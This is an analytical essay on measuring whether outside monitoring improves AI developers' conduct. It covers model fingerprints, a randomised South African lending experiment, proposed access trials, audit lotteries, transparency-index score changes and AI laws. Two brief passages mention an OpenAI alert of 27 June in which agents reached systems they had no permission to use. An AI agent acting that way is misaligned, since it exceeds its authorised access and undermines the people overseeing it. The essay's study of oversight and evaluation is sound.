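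These records depend on uploaders filling them in honestly. A platform could use them to warn everyone who built on a faulty model, and a licensor could use them to find firms that had missed a condition, but someone trying to evade a ban can leave the field blank or enter something false. An evaluator who measures compliance only among models with a declared origin will probably overestimate compliance across the site, because the uploaders who declare an origin tend to be more careful.

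Developers can instead try to build an identifying signal into the model. A watermark marks a model's text or images, while a fingerprint lets the developer recognise the model itself, ideally even after someone has adapted it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that both signals are harder to preserve in open-weight models than in hosted ones. Anyone with the weights can remove a signal, deliberately or accidentally, by training or editing the model. Tse and colleagues consider monitoring after release underdeveloped even with these techniques.

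Before relying on a fingerprint, a platform would need to know how often it misses derived models and how often it wrongly flags unrelated ones. The second rate matters a great deal on a large site. Suppose a fingerprint test catches 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Hugging Face had about 1.92 million models in August 2025. If 5,000 of them came from banned models, the test would correctly flag 4,500 and wrongly flag about 19,200, so fewer than one in five flagged models would be real matches. The platform would have to examine each flagged model by hand or delete thousands of unrelated ones. Testing only uploads that already look suspicious, such as those from accounts with previous violations, would reduce the number of false flags.

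That kind of targeting is feasible for archived models. Wang, Xu and Lin traced 3,820 archived files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts, and about 80% of the folders that held them had no description or an empty one. But a match shows only where a model came from, not who downloaded it or what they did with it. A firm that adapts a model for internal use also never posts a file to compare.

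## A randomised experiment that separates screening from enforcement

None of the AI cases so far assigned monitoring at random. Developers chose whether to admit testers, the Gender Shades researchers chose which companies to name, and Civitai's ban applied to every uploader at once. To separate the selection effect from the enforcement effect, an experimenter has to change who gets in without changing how much pressure they face, and change the pressure without changing who gets in. Bryan and colleagues use a formula that divides conduct into baseline care and a response to pressure. They ran this kind of experiment with small loans in South Africa.

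### Two promises and a phone call

The lender, Opportunity Finance South Africa, made unsecured loans averaging about 3,500 rand (US$400) to people with steady salaried jobs. From February 2008 to July 2009, it gave each borrower it approved a card to pass on to a friend. A friend who brought in the card and got a loan received 40 rand. The borrower who passed it on could earn 100 rand, about 2% of an average month's pay.

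A lottery decided which of two cards each referrer (the borrower making the recommendation) received. One card offered 100 rand as soon as the lender approved the friend's loan, and the other offered it only if the friend repaid on time. With the approval card, the referrer needed only a friend who would pass the credit check. With the repayment card, the referrer had a reason to choose someone reliable and then to make sure that they paid.

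Comparing the two kinds of card would therefore mix selection with enforcement, so Bryan and colleagues added a second lottery. After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned the referrer. It told half of the referrers with an approval card that they would earn another 100 rand if the friend repaid, and half of those with a repayment card that they would get their 100 rand at once, whether or not the friend repaid. It reminded everyone else of their existing terms, in case the call itself affected their behaviour. The referrers had already chosen whom to refer, so the news could affect only what they did afterwards.

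Each referrer got a single card so that they had to choose whom to recommend. Neither surprise made anyone worse off, since one added a bonus and the other paid it early. The staff who chased late payments did not know which terms applied to which loan.

The table gives the share of friends' loans that the lender wrote off as unrecoverable.

| | Card promised a bonus for approval | Card promised a bonus for repayment |
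|---|---|---|
| After the call, the referrer gains nothing if the friend repays | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| After the call, the referrer gains 100 rand if the friend repays | 4.7% | 9.2% |

No referrer in the top row had a financial stake in repayment after the call, so any systematic difference between the two top cells comes from whom the referrers chose. This is the selection effect. The two groups in each column chose friends under the same promise and differ only in their later stake, so comparing them measures the enforcement effect.

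Each column gives an estimate of the enforcement effect, and the gap between the estimates measures selection on responsiveness, which is the interaction in the earlier example of a gate combined with checks. If pressure had lowered write-offs more in the right-hand column, that would have meant the repayment card led referrers to choose friends who were easier to influence. The bottom row alone can't measure selection on baseline care, because the friends in its two cells may differ in both their reliability and their response to pressure.

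### What the loans showed

The lender handed out 4,408 cards. Only 430 friends came in with one, and 245 of them got loans. The table uses the 239 loans on which the lender had made a write-off decision. Negative numbers mean fewer write-offs, and the 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors. The paper rounds its differences separately, so one or two are a tenth of a point off the differences between the rates above.

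| Comparison | What it measures | Change in write-offs, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, right minus left | Selection on baseline reliability | +3.4 | −10.7 to +17.5 |
| Left column, bottom minus top | Enforcement among friends chosen for approval | −10.8 | −21.4 to −0.2 |
| Right column, bottom minus top | Enforcement among friends chosen for repayment | −9.6 | −21.9 to +2.7 |
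| Right column's change minus left column's | Selection on responsiveness | +1.1 | −15.6 to +17.8 |
| All four cells together | Enforcement | −10.2 | −18.4 to −2.0 |
| All four cells together | Selection | +4.0 | −4.0 to +12.0 |

Giving the referrer a stake in repayment cut write-offs from about 17% to 7%, a large effect for a bonus worth 3% of the average loan. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Testing for Peer Screening and Enforcement in Microlending* puts the reduction at 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the measure of default. The repayment card did not lead referrers to choose friends who were better borrowers. The estimate points to slightly worse borrowers, but the difference is well within what chance could produce.

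The intervals are wide because the trial produced so few bad loans. The published rates correspond to 9 write-offs among 58 loans, 10 among 53, 3 among 63 and 6 among 65, or 28 in total. Two more write-offs in the best cell would have raised its rate from under 5% to almost 8%. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a selection effect only if the effect was at least 11 or 12 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with screening that prevented a few write-offs in every hundred loans, which would be a worthwhile benefit to a lender. The data provide almost no information about selection on responsiveness.

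Referrers with repayment cards seem to have tried to choose well, since they recommended fewer relatives and more workmates and fellow churchgoers than other referrers did. But the lender had its own credit check, which 55% of referred applicants passed, compared with 23% of walk-in applicants. Referrers may have known who was creditworthy without knowing anything the check would have missed. The trial measures what peer screening adds to the lender's screening. Peer screening could add more where the lender knows less about its applicants.

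Bryan and colleagues also worry that the surprise may have sent a signal. The write-off rate was highest among friends whose referrers heard that their bonus no longer depended on repayment. Those referrers may have concluded that the lender didn't care much about being repaid. If so, the top right-hand cell is too high, which understates the effect of screening and, in that column, overstates the effect of enforcement.

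Without that cell, the left-hand column still shows an enforcement effect of 10.8 points, and the bottom row still shows no benefit from selection. The referrers who got the puzzling call also did not become noticeably worse at repaying their own loans. Bryan and colleagues conclude that signalling was probably not a major factor, but their intervals are too wide to exclude it.

An earlier experiment had almost 18 times as many loans but could not separate the effects as fully. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, worked with another South African lender, which wrote to 57,533 former clients offering loans at randomly chosen interest rates. Some of those who accepted unexpectedly got a lower rate than the letter offered. Some also learned that they would keep the low rate on later loans if they repaid this one. That promise cut default by 13% to 21%, while the rate in the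 letter had no significant effect on who defaulted.

However, all 4,348 borrowers in that experiment had their own reasons to repay. Someone who accepted a high rate might have been a riskier person or might have expected to make less effort, and the design could not separate these two explanations. The referral experiment addresses the equivalent problem by including two groups with no repayment bonus for the referrer.

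### A version for a gated model

No one appears to have completed a trial like this with access to an AI model, so the version below is a proposal. It needs a model that the developer would be willing to release without a gate, such as one that transcribes speech in a minor language. The gate would exist only for the experiment, and a user who got past it would do little damage.

| Loan experiment | Gated-model version |
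|---|---|
| Borrower with one card | Institution with a few places to fill |
| Friend who applies for a loan | Applicant whom the institution vouches for |
| Lender's credit check | Developer's own review of the application |
| 100 rand for approval or for repayment | Free computing time for approval or for six months of clean use |
| Surprise phone call | Surprise message after approval |
| Write-off | Licence breach that turns up in a standard inspection |

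Universities, professional associations and companies could vouch for applicants. A lottery would decide whether each institution was promised computing time for every applicant the developer approves or the same amount for every applicant with a clean record after six months. After the approvals, half of the first group would be offered an extra reward for clean use, and half of the second would get their reward immediately and unconditionally.

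If institutions that were promised a reward for clean use picked better applicants, even when the developer later dropped that condition, vouching would be worth adding to the developer's form. If the benefit appeared only when the institution kept a stake in the applicant's conduct, the developer could accept almost any reasonable institution as a voucher and focus on holding it responsible afterwards. The experiment would measure pressure from the voucher but not from the developer's own checks, which should be identical in all four groups, as the lender's debt collection was.

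The experiment has to randomise institutions, because one institution can't work under two promises at once. It should take its measurements on individual applicants. Each institution should have fewer places than candidates, for the same reason that each borrower got only one card.

Choosing an outcome is harder. A breach has to be common enough to measure and to leave room for improvement, and inspectors have to look for it in the same way in every group. Missing licence notices would not work, because almost no one includes the notices, and a voucher could not pick out the few who do. The audit by Jewitt and colleagues showed that hardly any models carry them. Even among the 249 items from Google and Meta, none had both the licence text and the copyright notice.

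Changing the licence is a better candidate. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of cases where developers put a model into an application, they removed restrictive terms by switching to a permissive licence. An inspector can look for this in anything the user publishes, but should read the files, because uploaders choose their own licence labels on Hugging Face and software can't interpret vague ones such as "other".

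### What happens after the download

Most users will never publish anything, and the developer can't see what they do with the model in private. Restricting the results to users who publish would leave an unrepresentative sample, and the direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in AI supply chains, notes that makers who disclose their models' training data may follow better or worse licensing practices than the rest.

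One remedy is to make a later inspection a condition of access for every user, whatever group their institution is in. An inspector could hold a video call six months after the download, look at how the user runs the model and ask for a list of copies. Some users will refuse or disappear, and the trial's success could depend on them.

Suppose each half of the trial has 200 users. Where the voucher has no stake, 190 accept inspection and 38 of them are in breach, or 20%. Where the voucher has a stake, 170 accept and 17 are in breach, or 10%. The breach rate among inspected users is halved, but this may be because the stake led more users in breach to refuse inspection. If everyone who refused was in breach, the totals are 48 and 47 out of 200, and enforcement had almost no effect on breaches. Reporting both calculations is more honest than leaving out the users who refused.

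The alternative is to run the trial on the developer's own servers, where logs record every request. This solves the measurement problem, but as with staged release, good conduct on the server may not carry over to a copy of the model run at home.

### Consent and contact between groups

Because the experiment depends on a surprise, researchers can't explain everything in advance. Institutions and applicants could agree at the start to the inspection and to research on access rules in which their rewards may improve but never get worse, without being told how the rewards might change. But users would learn from the consent form that someone will check, which may make every group more careful and so reduce the voucher's effect.

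Researchers who send security warnings to website owners have faced similar problems. In *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues*, Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues (2021) advise them to seek ethical review early, let people opt out, and debrief all participants, including the control group, at the end. They add that concealing an experiment may conflict with data protection law, which in Europe can require researchers to tell people that they are processing their data. The same law would apply to a model trial that keeps records on named users.

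Participants who receive different messages may also compare them on social media, or discover that the same company runs their systems. In a model trial, two departments of one university might learn that they have different terms, or a user in one group might give the weights to a user in another. Assigning the whole university to one group prevents most of this. Sending all the surprise messages on the same day also helps.

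The website studies are the closest completed experiments to the enforcement half of the proposal, because outsiders with no power to punish contacted people who were breaking a rule. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) identified German websites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses, a practice a German court had ruled a breach of privacy law. They randomly assigned whether and how each of 4,594 owners would be notified.

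During the two-month study, 56.6% of the owners who got a message fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of those who got none. Among owners who got a letter from a university law group presenting the fault as a legal matter, 76.3% fixed it, compared with 33.9% of those who got an email from computer scientists presenting it as a privacy problem.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a similar trial with 1,359 German website operators whose sites were leaking information. Of those the researchers contacted, 48.9% fixed the problem within a month, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Describing the danger in more detail did not help and sometimes made letters less effective.

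These results show that a polite message from a stranger can change conduct, but they probably overstate what a notice to model users would achieve. The faults were easy to fix, and outsiders could see them without the owner's help. Part of the effect also came from telling owners something new, since 19.5% of those who answered the first study's survey said they hadn't known their site used the tracking service. Neither experiment had a gate, so they provide no evidence about selection.

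### How many users the trial needs

Two standard choices determine the size of a trial. Significance of 5% means that if the pressure does nothing, the trial will wrongly report an effect one time in 20. Power of 80% means that if the effect is as large as expected, the trial will detect it four times in five. If p₁ is the breach rate without pressure, p₂ the rate with it and p̄ the average of the two, each arm (one side of a comparison) needs about

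n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. The required number of users rises steeply as the expected effect shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Breach rate without pressure | Breach rate with pressure | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 20% | 16% | 1,447 |
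| 35.5% | 25.5% | 332 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |

The last row also describes a trial in which the true rates are 20% and 10% but inspectors notice only half of the breaches. Missing half of the breaches more than doubles the number of users needed, even when detection is equally poor in both arms. Spending on better inspections may therefore achieve more than spending on recruitment.

Each arm of the enforcement comparison contains two of the four cells, so 199 users per arm means 398 in total, or about 100 per cell. That assumes the voucher's pressure works equally well on both sets of applicants. To measure selection, the trial has to compare the two top cells alone. If selection also lowered breaches from 20% to 10%, detecting the drop would take 199 users per cell, or about 800 in total. Detecting ten points of selection on responsiveness would take about 1,600. An experimenter who can recruit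 only 400 users should say in advance that the trial is about enforcement, or an inconclusive result on selection will look like evidence that screening doesn't work.

Applicants from the same institution also tend to behave alike, which makes each additional one less informative. If every institution vouches for m people and the correlation between them is ρ (rho), the required sample grows by a factor of

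1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten applicants per institution and a correlation of 0.05 between applicants from the same institution, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.45. Each arm then needs 289 users instead of 199, drawn from 29 institutions, so the smallest version of the trial needs about 60 institutions in total. The correlation is a guess, and a small pilot would be the best way to estimate it.

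Recruiting may be the biggest obstacle. In South Africa the lender handed out 18 cards for every loan it made. At that rate, 398 approved users would require about 7,200 invitations, and a trial designed to detect a fall from 20% to 16% would require 52,000. Letting each institution vouch for ten people reduces the number of institutions to approach, but with too many places, institutions no longer have to choose whom to vouch for. A large hosting platform could probably run the smaller trial, but a single developer with a minor model probably could not.

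### When there are only a few developers

Nobody can recruit 199 frontier developers. Suppose a regulator has six, and picks three at random to audit this year, leaving the rest for next year. There are only 20 ways to choose the first three. Even if audits had no effect, all three audited companies would behave better than the other three one time in 20. That result would therefore be barely convincing, and any weaker one would not be convincing. With eight companies there are 70 ways to choose the first four, which is better but still crude.

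A regulator can learn more from the same companies by randomly varying each one's chance of an audit over time. At the start of every quarter, a lottery could set each developer's chance of an unannounced audit at one in two or one in 20, and the regulator would tell the developer which. An independent scorer would then rate the developer's conduct every quarter, whether or not an audit took place. The scorer might, for example, use records the developer already has to keep to check whether it ran all the tests it committed to in its safety framework. Better conduct in high-chance quarters would be an enforcement effect, because the comparison is within the same company and the lottery set the odds.

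The experiment needs to vary the odds of an audit and announce them. If the chance were always one in four, a developer would take the same care in every quarter, so comparing audited quarters with unaudited ones would miss the deterrent effect and pick up only what the developer repaired after an audit. Repairs also last, so a low-chance quarter that follows a high-chance one will look better than it should, and comparing the two will understate the effect of higher odds. Leaving a quarter between changes would reduce this problem but lengthen the study.

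The lottery could instead choose which releases to check, and its timing determines what it measures. If the developer learns early in training that an outsider will examine a model, any extra care it takes will affect the model before the tester arrives. If it learns only after handing over the finished version and its test results, it is too late for extra care, and a comparison with unchecked releases measures only the repairs. Using both kinds of draw would separate the effects of extra care and repairs, much as the surprise phone call separated the effects for the loans.

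The sample would still be small. Six developers with five releases a year each would give 30 releases, or 15 in each arm. That is just enough to detect a fall from 60% to about 10% in the share of releases with a missing test. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% would take about 97 releases in each arm, or more than six years, by which time the models and tests would have changed.

A lottery can also assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Drawing from a list of qualified teams, after removing any with a conflict of interest, would stop this directly. The reform in Gujarat included such a lottery, which covered hundreds of factories. There are only a handful of AI developers, but each could draw a different team for each release. If one team consistently found more faults than another in the same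 company's models, the difference would probably come from the auditors, since the company didn't choose them. The regulator could then test whether developers take more care after drawing a strict team.

All of these designs need the developer's consent or a legal duty, and with consent alone the results will cover only volunteers.

### When withholding enforcement is wrong

These experiments deliberately leave some people under less pressure than others. That is defensible if nobody knows whether the pressure works, the monitor couldn't check everyone anyway, and the worst likely breach is minor. The study of the tracking service met these conditions fairly well. Without the study, most of the sites would have had no warning, and the researchers thought the setting's real effect on privacy was limited.

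It would be wrong to leave a control group unchecked with models that make sexual images of real people, or that give serious help with break-ins or weapons, because the harm would fall on people outside the experiment who had not agreed to it. An evaluator can still randomise additional pressure in such cases, provided every group gets at least the protection it would have had without the trial. For instance, a platform could remove every abusive model as soon as it finds it, and choose by lottery which uploaders also receive a personal warning against uploading another. The trial would then measure the effect of the warning but not of the removal, which a regulator might also want to know.

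If inspectors find a breach that puts someone in danger, they should record it first, so that it stays in the results, and then act on it immediately, whichever group the user belongs to. Likewise, an auditor who found something like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when agents were already reaching systems they had no permission to use, would have to report it even if the company had drawn a low-chance quarter.

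## Separating the effects without an experiment

Governments seldom choose at random which companies a new law covers, and ratings bodies score the companies they consider important. An evaluator therefore has to find a comparison group in observational data, and three designs can do this. Each replaces random assignment with an assumption about what the companies would have done without monitoring, which nobody can fully check.

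### Three designs and their assumptions

The most common design is a before-and-after comparison with an unaffected group, which economists call difference-in-differences. If M is the average score of the monitored companies and U that of the others,

effect = (M after − M before) − (U after − U before)

Suppose the average score of companies under a new audit rule rises from 50 to 70, while the average for other companies rises from 40 to 52. The estimated effect is 20 − 12, or 8 points. The groups can start at different levels, because a permanent difference in baseline care cancels out. The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Scores from several earlier years make this assumption easier to judge, but the face-analysis re-audit had none for the companies it added. The design also fails if the rule affects the comparison group. Hugging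 Face would have been a bad comparison group for Civitai's ban on models of real people, because users re-uploaded the deleted models there.

The second design uses a legal threshold. If a law covers only models or companies above a certain size, an evaluator can compare those just above the line with those just below it, which should be similar except that the law doesn't cover them. This assumes that nothing else changes at the line and that companies can't choose their side of it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer could stop a training run just short of that. An unusual cluster of models just below the line would suggest that developers are doing so. Even if both assumptions hold, the result applies only to models near the threshold, and the largest developers are far above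 it.

The third design compares companies that a rule already covers with companies that it will cover later. It assumes that the start dates are unrelated to how the companies' conduct was already changing, and that the companies still waiting haven't started to prepare. Only companies that the rule doesn't yet cover belong in the comparison group. For example, suppose that a rule improves a company's score by 10 points in every year it applies, and that it covers company A from 2027 and company B from 2028. In 2028 both scores rise by 10 points, so an evaluator who compares B with A will wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect on B.

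### A transparency score that fell by 17 points

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives large AI developers up to 100 points, one for each item of information they disclose, such as where their training data came from. Researchers mainly at Stanford have published three editions, with average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the fall, but warned that the criteria had changed.

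The index is itself a third-party monitor. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, thought it had probably contributed to that year's improvement. By the same reasoning, the next year's fall would mean that its influence had worn off. Both conclusions depend on how much of the change came from the companies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, only nine of which had been in the 2024 edition. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies no longer included had averaged about 63. The table shows the averages recalculated for fixed groups of companies.

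| Companies compared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year (10, 14 and 13) | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own reports both times | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| The six scored in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

For the nine companies present in both years, the fall was 6.1 points, about a third of the headline figure. The rest comes from changes in which companies were on the list. The smaller fall isn't a general trend, since IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and the French developer Mistral lost 37.

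The third row controls for who supplied the information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report for the index and could include unpublished information. In 2025 the index team had to write the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, from public sources. Company-written reports averaged 54 points that year, and the team's averaged 25. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the fall is less than two points.

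Two points isn't necessarily the right answer, because a company that stops reporting has become less open, and dropping it from the sample removes the kind of change the index is meant to detect. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Mistral's case is harder still, because the index scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. An evaluator should report both the nine-company and the seven-company figures and explain why they differ.

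### The yardstick changed too

Comparing the same companies each year doesn't account for changes in the questions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, nine were unchanged, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some indicators stricter. In 2024, a company earned a point for a clear but incomplete description of its model's capabilities, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

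If the new indicators are six points harder on average for the nine companies, that would explain the entire fall in their scores. For the seven that wrote their own reports, two points would be enough. Nobody has measured the difference in difficulty. Rescoring the 2024 reports with the 2025 indicators would exaggerate it, because the companies wrote those reports without knowing the new questions. Asking the same companies both sets of questions in one year would be better.

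Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into replying to their draft results. In 2025 scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies replied, mostly because they clarified or added something. That is more than the nine companies lost between editions, so a company could drop several places because the employee who used to handle these replies had left.

The strongest evidence of a real decline comes from individual disclosures on matters that both editions covered. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. These examples don't depend on how strict the index is, but there are too few to support an average.

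The 2024 rise has the opposite problem. Bommasani and colleagues kept all 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies for reports instead of searching for public information themselves. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75, and OpenAI gained one point. Part of the rise was a change in conduct, since the 14 companies in the 2024 edition disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. Some of the rest may be information that the 2023 searches missed. No two editions share both the questions and the method, so the series doesn't contain a clean before-and-after comparison.

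The study of the White House commitments found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about protecting model weights by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 disclosed their measures in 2025, and they attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted at some companies. They had direct contact with the companies, so the claim is credible for those cases. But the two studies cover different lists of companies and use different scoring rules, so the gap between their results can't be used as the size of the effect.

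The Future of Life Institute's safety ranking has similar difficulties. In 2026 it added Mistral, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Meta rose two places to fourth, but a company can rise without improving if others get worse.

### Signatories of the EU code

Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed the EU's code of practice, counting xAI, which signed only part of it. They averaged 45.0 points, compared with 33.8 for the other five. Wan and colleagues don't credit the code for the 11.2-point gap. The code came out midway through their work, and the penalties under the AI Act had not begun. They also disclose that Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the code.

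At least five explanations fit the gap.

| Explanation | What is known so far | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing made companies more open | Companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025, before the final code appeared | Scores on unchanged indicators for several years before and after signing |
| Companies prepared for the code before they signed | Google's safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the code names | Dated versions of company documents, starting before the first draft of the code |
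| Open companies found signing cheap | IBM already scored 64 in 2024, above the average | Scores from before anyone drafted the code |
| Business customers demand documentation | The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and three of them signed | Signatories and non-signatories that sell to the same kind of customer |
| Signatories more often wrote their own reports | Five of the eight did, compared with two of the other five | Scores for every company based only on public information |

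The published scores allow a rough test of the last explanation. Signatories led by 7.9 points among companies that wrote their own reports and by 2.0 points among companies whose reports the index team wrote. Both leads are smaller than the overall gap of 11.2 points, so some of that gap reflects who wrote the report. The overall gap also depends heavily on individual companies. Counting xAI as a non-signatory raises it to 18.9 points, while leaving out IBM lowers it to 4.1.

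### What 13 companies can show

With so few companies, the evaluator can use a permutation test, as in the example of a regulator that audits three of six developers. The evaluator labels every possible set of eight companies "signatories" in turn and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

There are 1,287 ways to choose eight companies from 13. In 290 of them (23%), the chosen companies lead by 11.2 points or more, and in 45% the gap is at least that large in either direction. Chance alone could therefore easily produce the observed gap. Even a small percentage would not have proved that the code worked, because the test treats every set of signatories as equally likely, while real companies decide for themselves whether to sign.

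The same test is useful for a before-and-after comparison. Of the nine companies scored in both years, the seven signatories lost 2.4 points on average, and the two non-signatories, AI21 Labs and Meta, lost 19. The difference, 16.6 points, is the code's apparent effect. If the stricter scoring lowered both groups' scores equally, it cancels out, which makes this estimate look better than the simple comparison.

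The conclusion that the code raised scores is almost certainly wrong, since the code came too late to have had much influence on them. There are 36 ways to pick two non-signatories from nine companies, and eight of them (22%) give a gap at least as large. The gap shows how big an apparent effect selection and luck can produce in this sample, and anyone who claims that the code raised scores in a later edition should have to show considerably more than that.

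Another weakness is that some companies have no score, and bounds show how much those companies could change the average. The index team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13. The average for all the companies contacted would be 23 if the other ten had all scored zero, and 66 if they had all scored 100. In 2024 the team contacted 19 companies and scored 14, which gives a range of 43 to 69. The ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the scores can't show that openness fell among the companies contacted.

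If we assume that the missing companies would have done no better than the average of those scored, the ranges shrink to 43–58 for 2024 and 23–41 for 2025, and they no longer overlap. This assumption is plausible because the companies that were scored without submitting a report did much worse than the others. Under it, the missing companies can't explain the fall, though changes in the scoring criteria and in the list of companies contacted still could. Bounds let a reader see which assumption produced the conclusion and reject that assumption if it seems unreasonable.

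### Incidents found inside and outside

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) compares how organisations handled 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Software searched the reports for signs of practices that the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US agency NIST call for. Organisations found 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456.

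| Measure | Found internally (24) | Found by others (456) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial compliance with the AI Act's rule on monitoring after release | 87.5% (21) | 5.3% (24) |
| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 95.8% (23) | 58.1% (265) |

A test related to the permutation test gives odds of less than one in 1,000 that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the first row, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Mumtaz and colleagues warn about two forms of selection. Organisations that monitor their own systems may be better run in general, and might have scored well without the monitoring. The database also probably misses many incidents that organisations found and fixed before outsiders heard of them, which Mumtaz and colleagues think tilts the internal group towards well-run organisations.

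A bound shows roughly how much the missing incidents could matter. Suppose that organisations found other incidents internally, handled all of them badly and kept them quiet. It would take 375 of these to bring the internal rate down to 5.3%, because 21 out of 399 is the same proportion as 24 out of 456. Nobody knows how many AI failures companies keep to themselves, so the number could be that high.

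The coding has a more basic problem. To judge compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, the software used both keywords in the reports and how the incident came to light. Internal detection therefore counted as evidence of compliance, so the comparison partly compares detection with itself. The NIST score also includes monitoring, though mixed with other practices. A fairer outcome would be something that follows detection, such as whether the organisation withdrew the system or told the people affected. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 illustrates the difference between detection and response, since it came from the company's own tool but did not stop the test.

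"Compliance" is also a misleading word here, because the AI Act's rule on monitoring high-risk systems did not yet apply to any of these incidents. The 5.3% figure is the share of incidents in which public reports contained signs of a practice that the law would later require.

Mumtaz and colleagues nevertheless use the 24 incidents as a stand-in for good governance, and suggest that compliance with the Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%. They say the figure isn't a causal estimate and present it as a reason to prioritise internal monitoring. It is weak even for that purpose, because the coding would favour monitoring whether or not monitoring improved anything else. They suggest a matched comparison as a next step. Following the same organisations before and after they introduced monitoring would be better still. This would require the organisations' internal records, because the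 database lacks incidents that never became public.

### Laws that allow a comparison

Several legal dates could provide better evidence, if evaluators collect the baseline in time.

| Date | What changes | Possible comparison | How early action distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines | The same duties before and after the Commission could enforce them | Developers that complied when the duties began in 2025 leave little to improve, so enforcement looks weak |
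| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | How quickly the same developers report incidents before and after | Developers that sped up in 2026 make the law look weaker |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Act's duties reach models that were on the EU market before August 2025 | A developer's older models against its newer ones | A developer that updates all its documents at once erases the difference |
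| 2028 | Illinois begins to require audits | Developers with no earlier outside assessor against those that had one | A trial audit in 2027 raises the "before" score |

The EU date is the most interesting one for separating the effect of a rule from the effect of enforcing it. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish a breach. Any improvement in that year came from information, good will or the expectation of later penalties. A further jump after August 2026 would be better evidence that enforcement has an effect, provided that a comparison group didn't jump as well.

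The transparency index could supply the comparison within each company. Wan and colleagues aligned some of their indicators with the EU's template for the compulsory summary of training data, and they expect the 2026 scores to improve as a result. Companies have no equivalent duty to publish the information covered by other indicators, such as the cost of building a model. If disclosure improves for training data but not for costs, the law is a more likely cause than a general change in attitudes to disclosure. The test works only if the next edition keeps the 2025 indicators. It would also overstate the gain in openness if companies moved staff from voluntary disclosures to compulsory ones.

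Comparing models on either side of the 10²⁵-operation threshold is less promising for now. An outsider needs to know which side a model is on, and in the 2025 index only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run used. The Commission can demand the figure, so it is better placed to do this study than any university.

The American laws take effect on different dates but mostly cover the same companies. Both California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When New York's law begins, the companies it covers will already have been under California's for a year, so there will be no similar group left without such rules to compare them with. Smaller developers could be a comparison group, but they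 differ in staff, money and public attention. A developer that passes $500 million later comes under the rules at a different date, but its fast growth also changes its conduct in other ways.

The two laws differ in details such as reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident in most cases, and New York will give it 72 hours. An evaluator could compare how long the same developers take to report incidents before and after January 2027. Incidents are rare and vary in severity, so the comparison would produce a set of individual cases more than a statistic.

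The Illinois audits come closest to showing how audits affect developers that never volunteered for them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted outside assessors by the end of 2026, so a compulsory audit adds less for them. If audits improve conduct, the gain should be larger at companies with no previous assessor. But a careless company also has more room to improve and may have been about to do so anyway, so several years of earlier scores matter.

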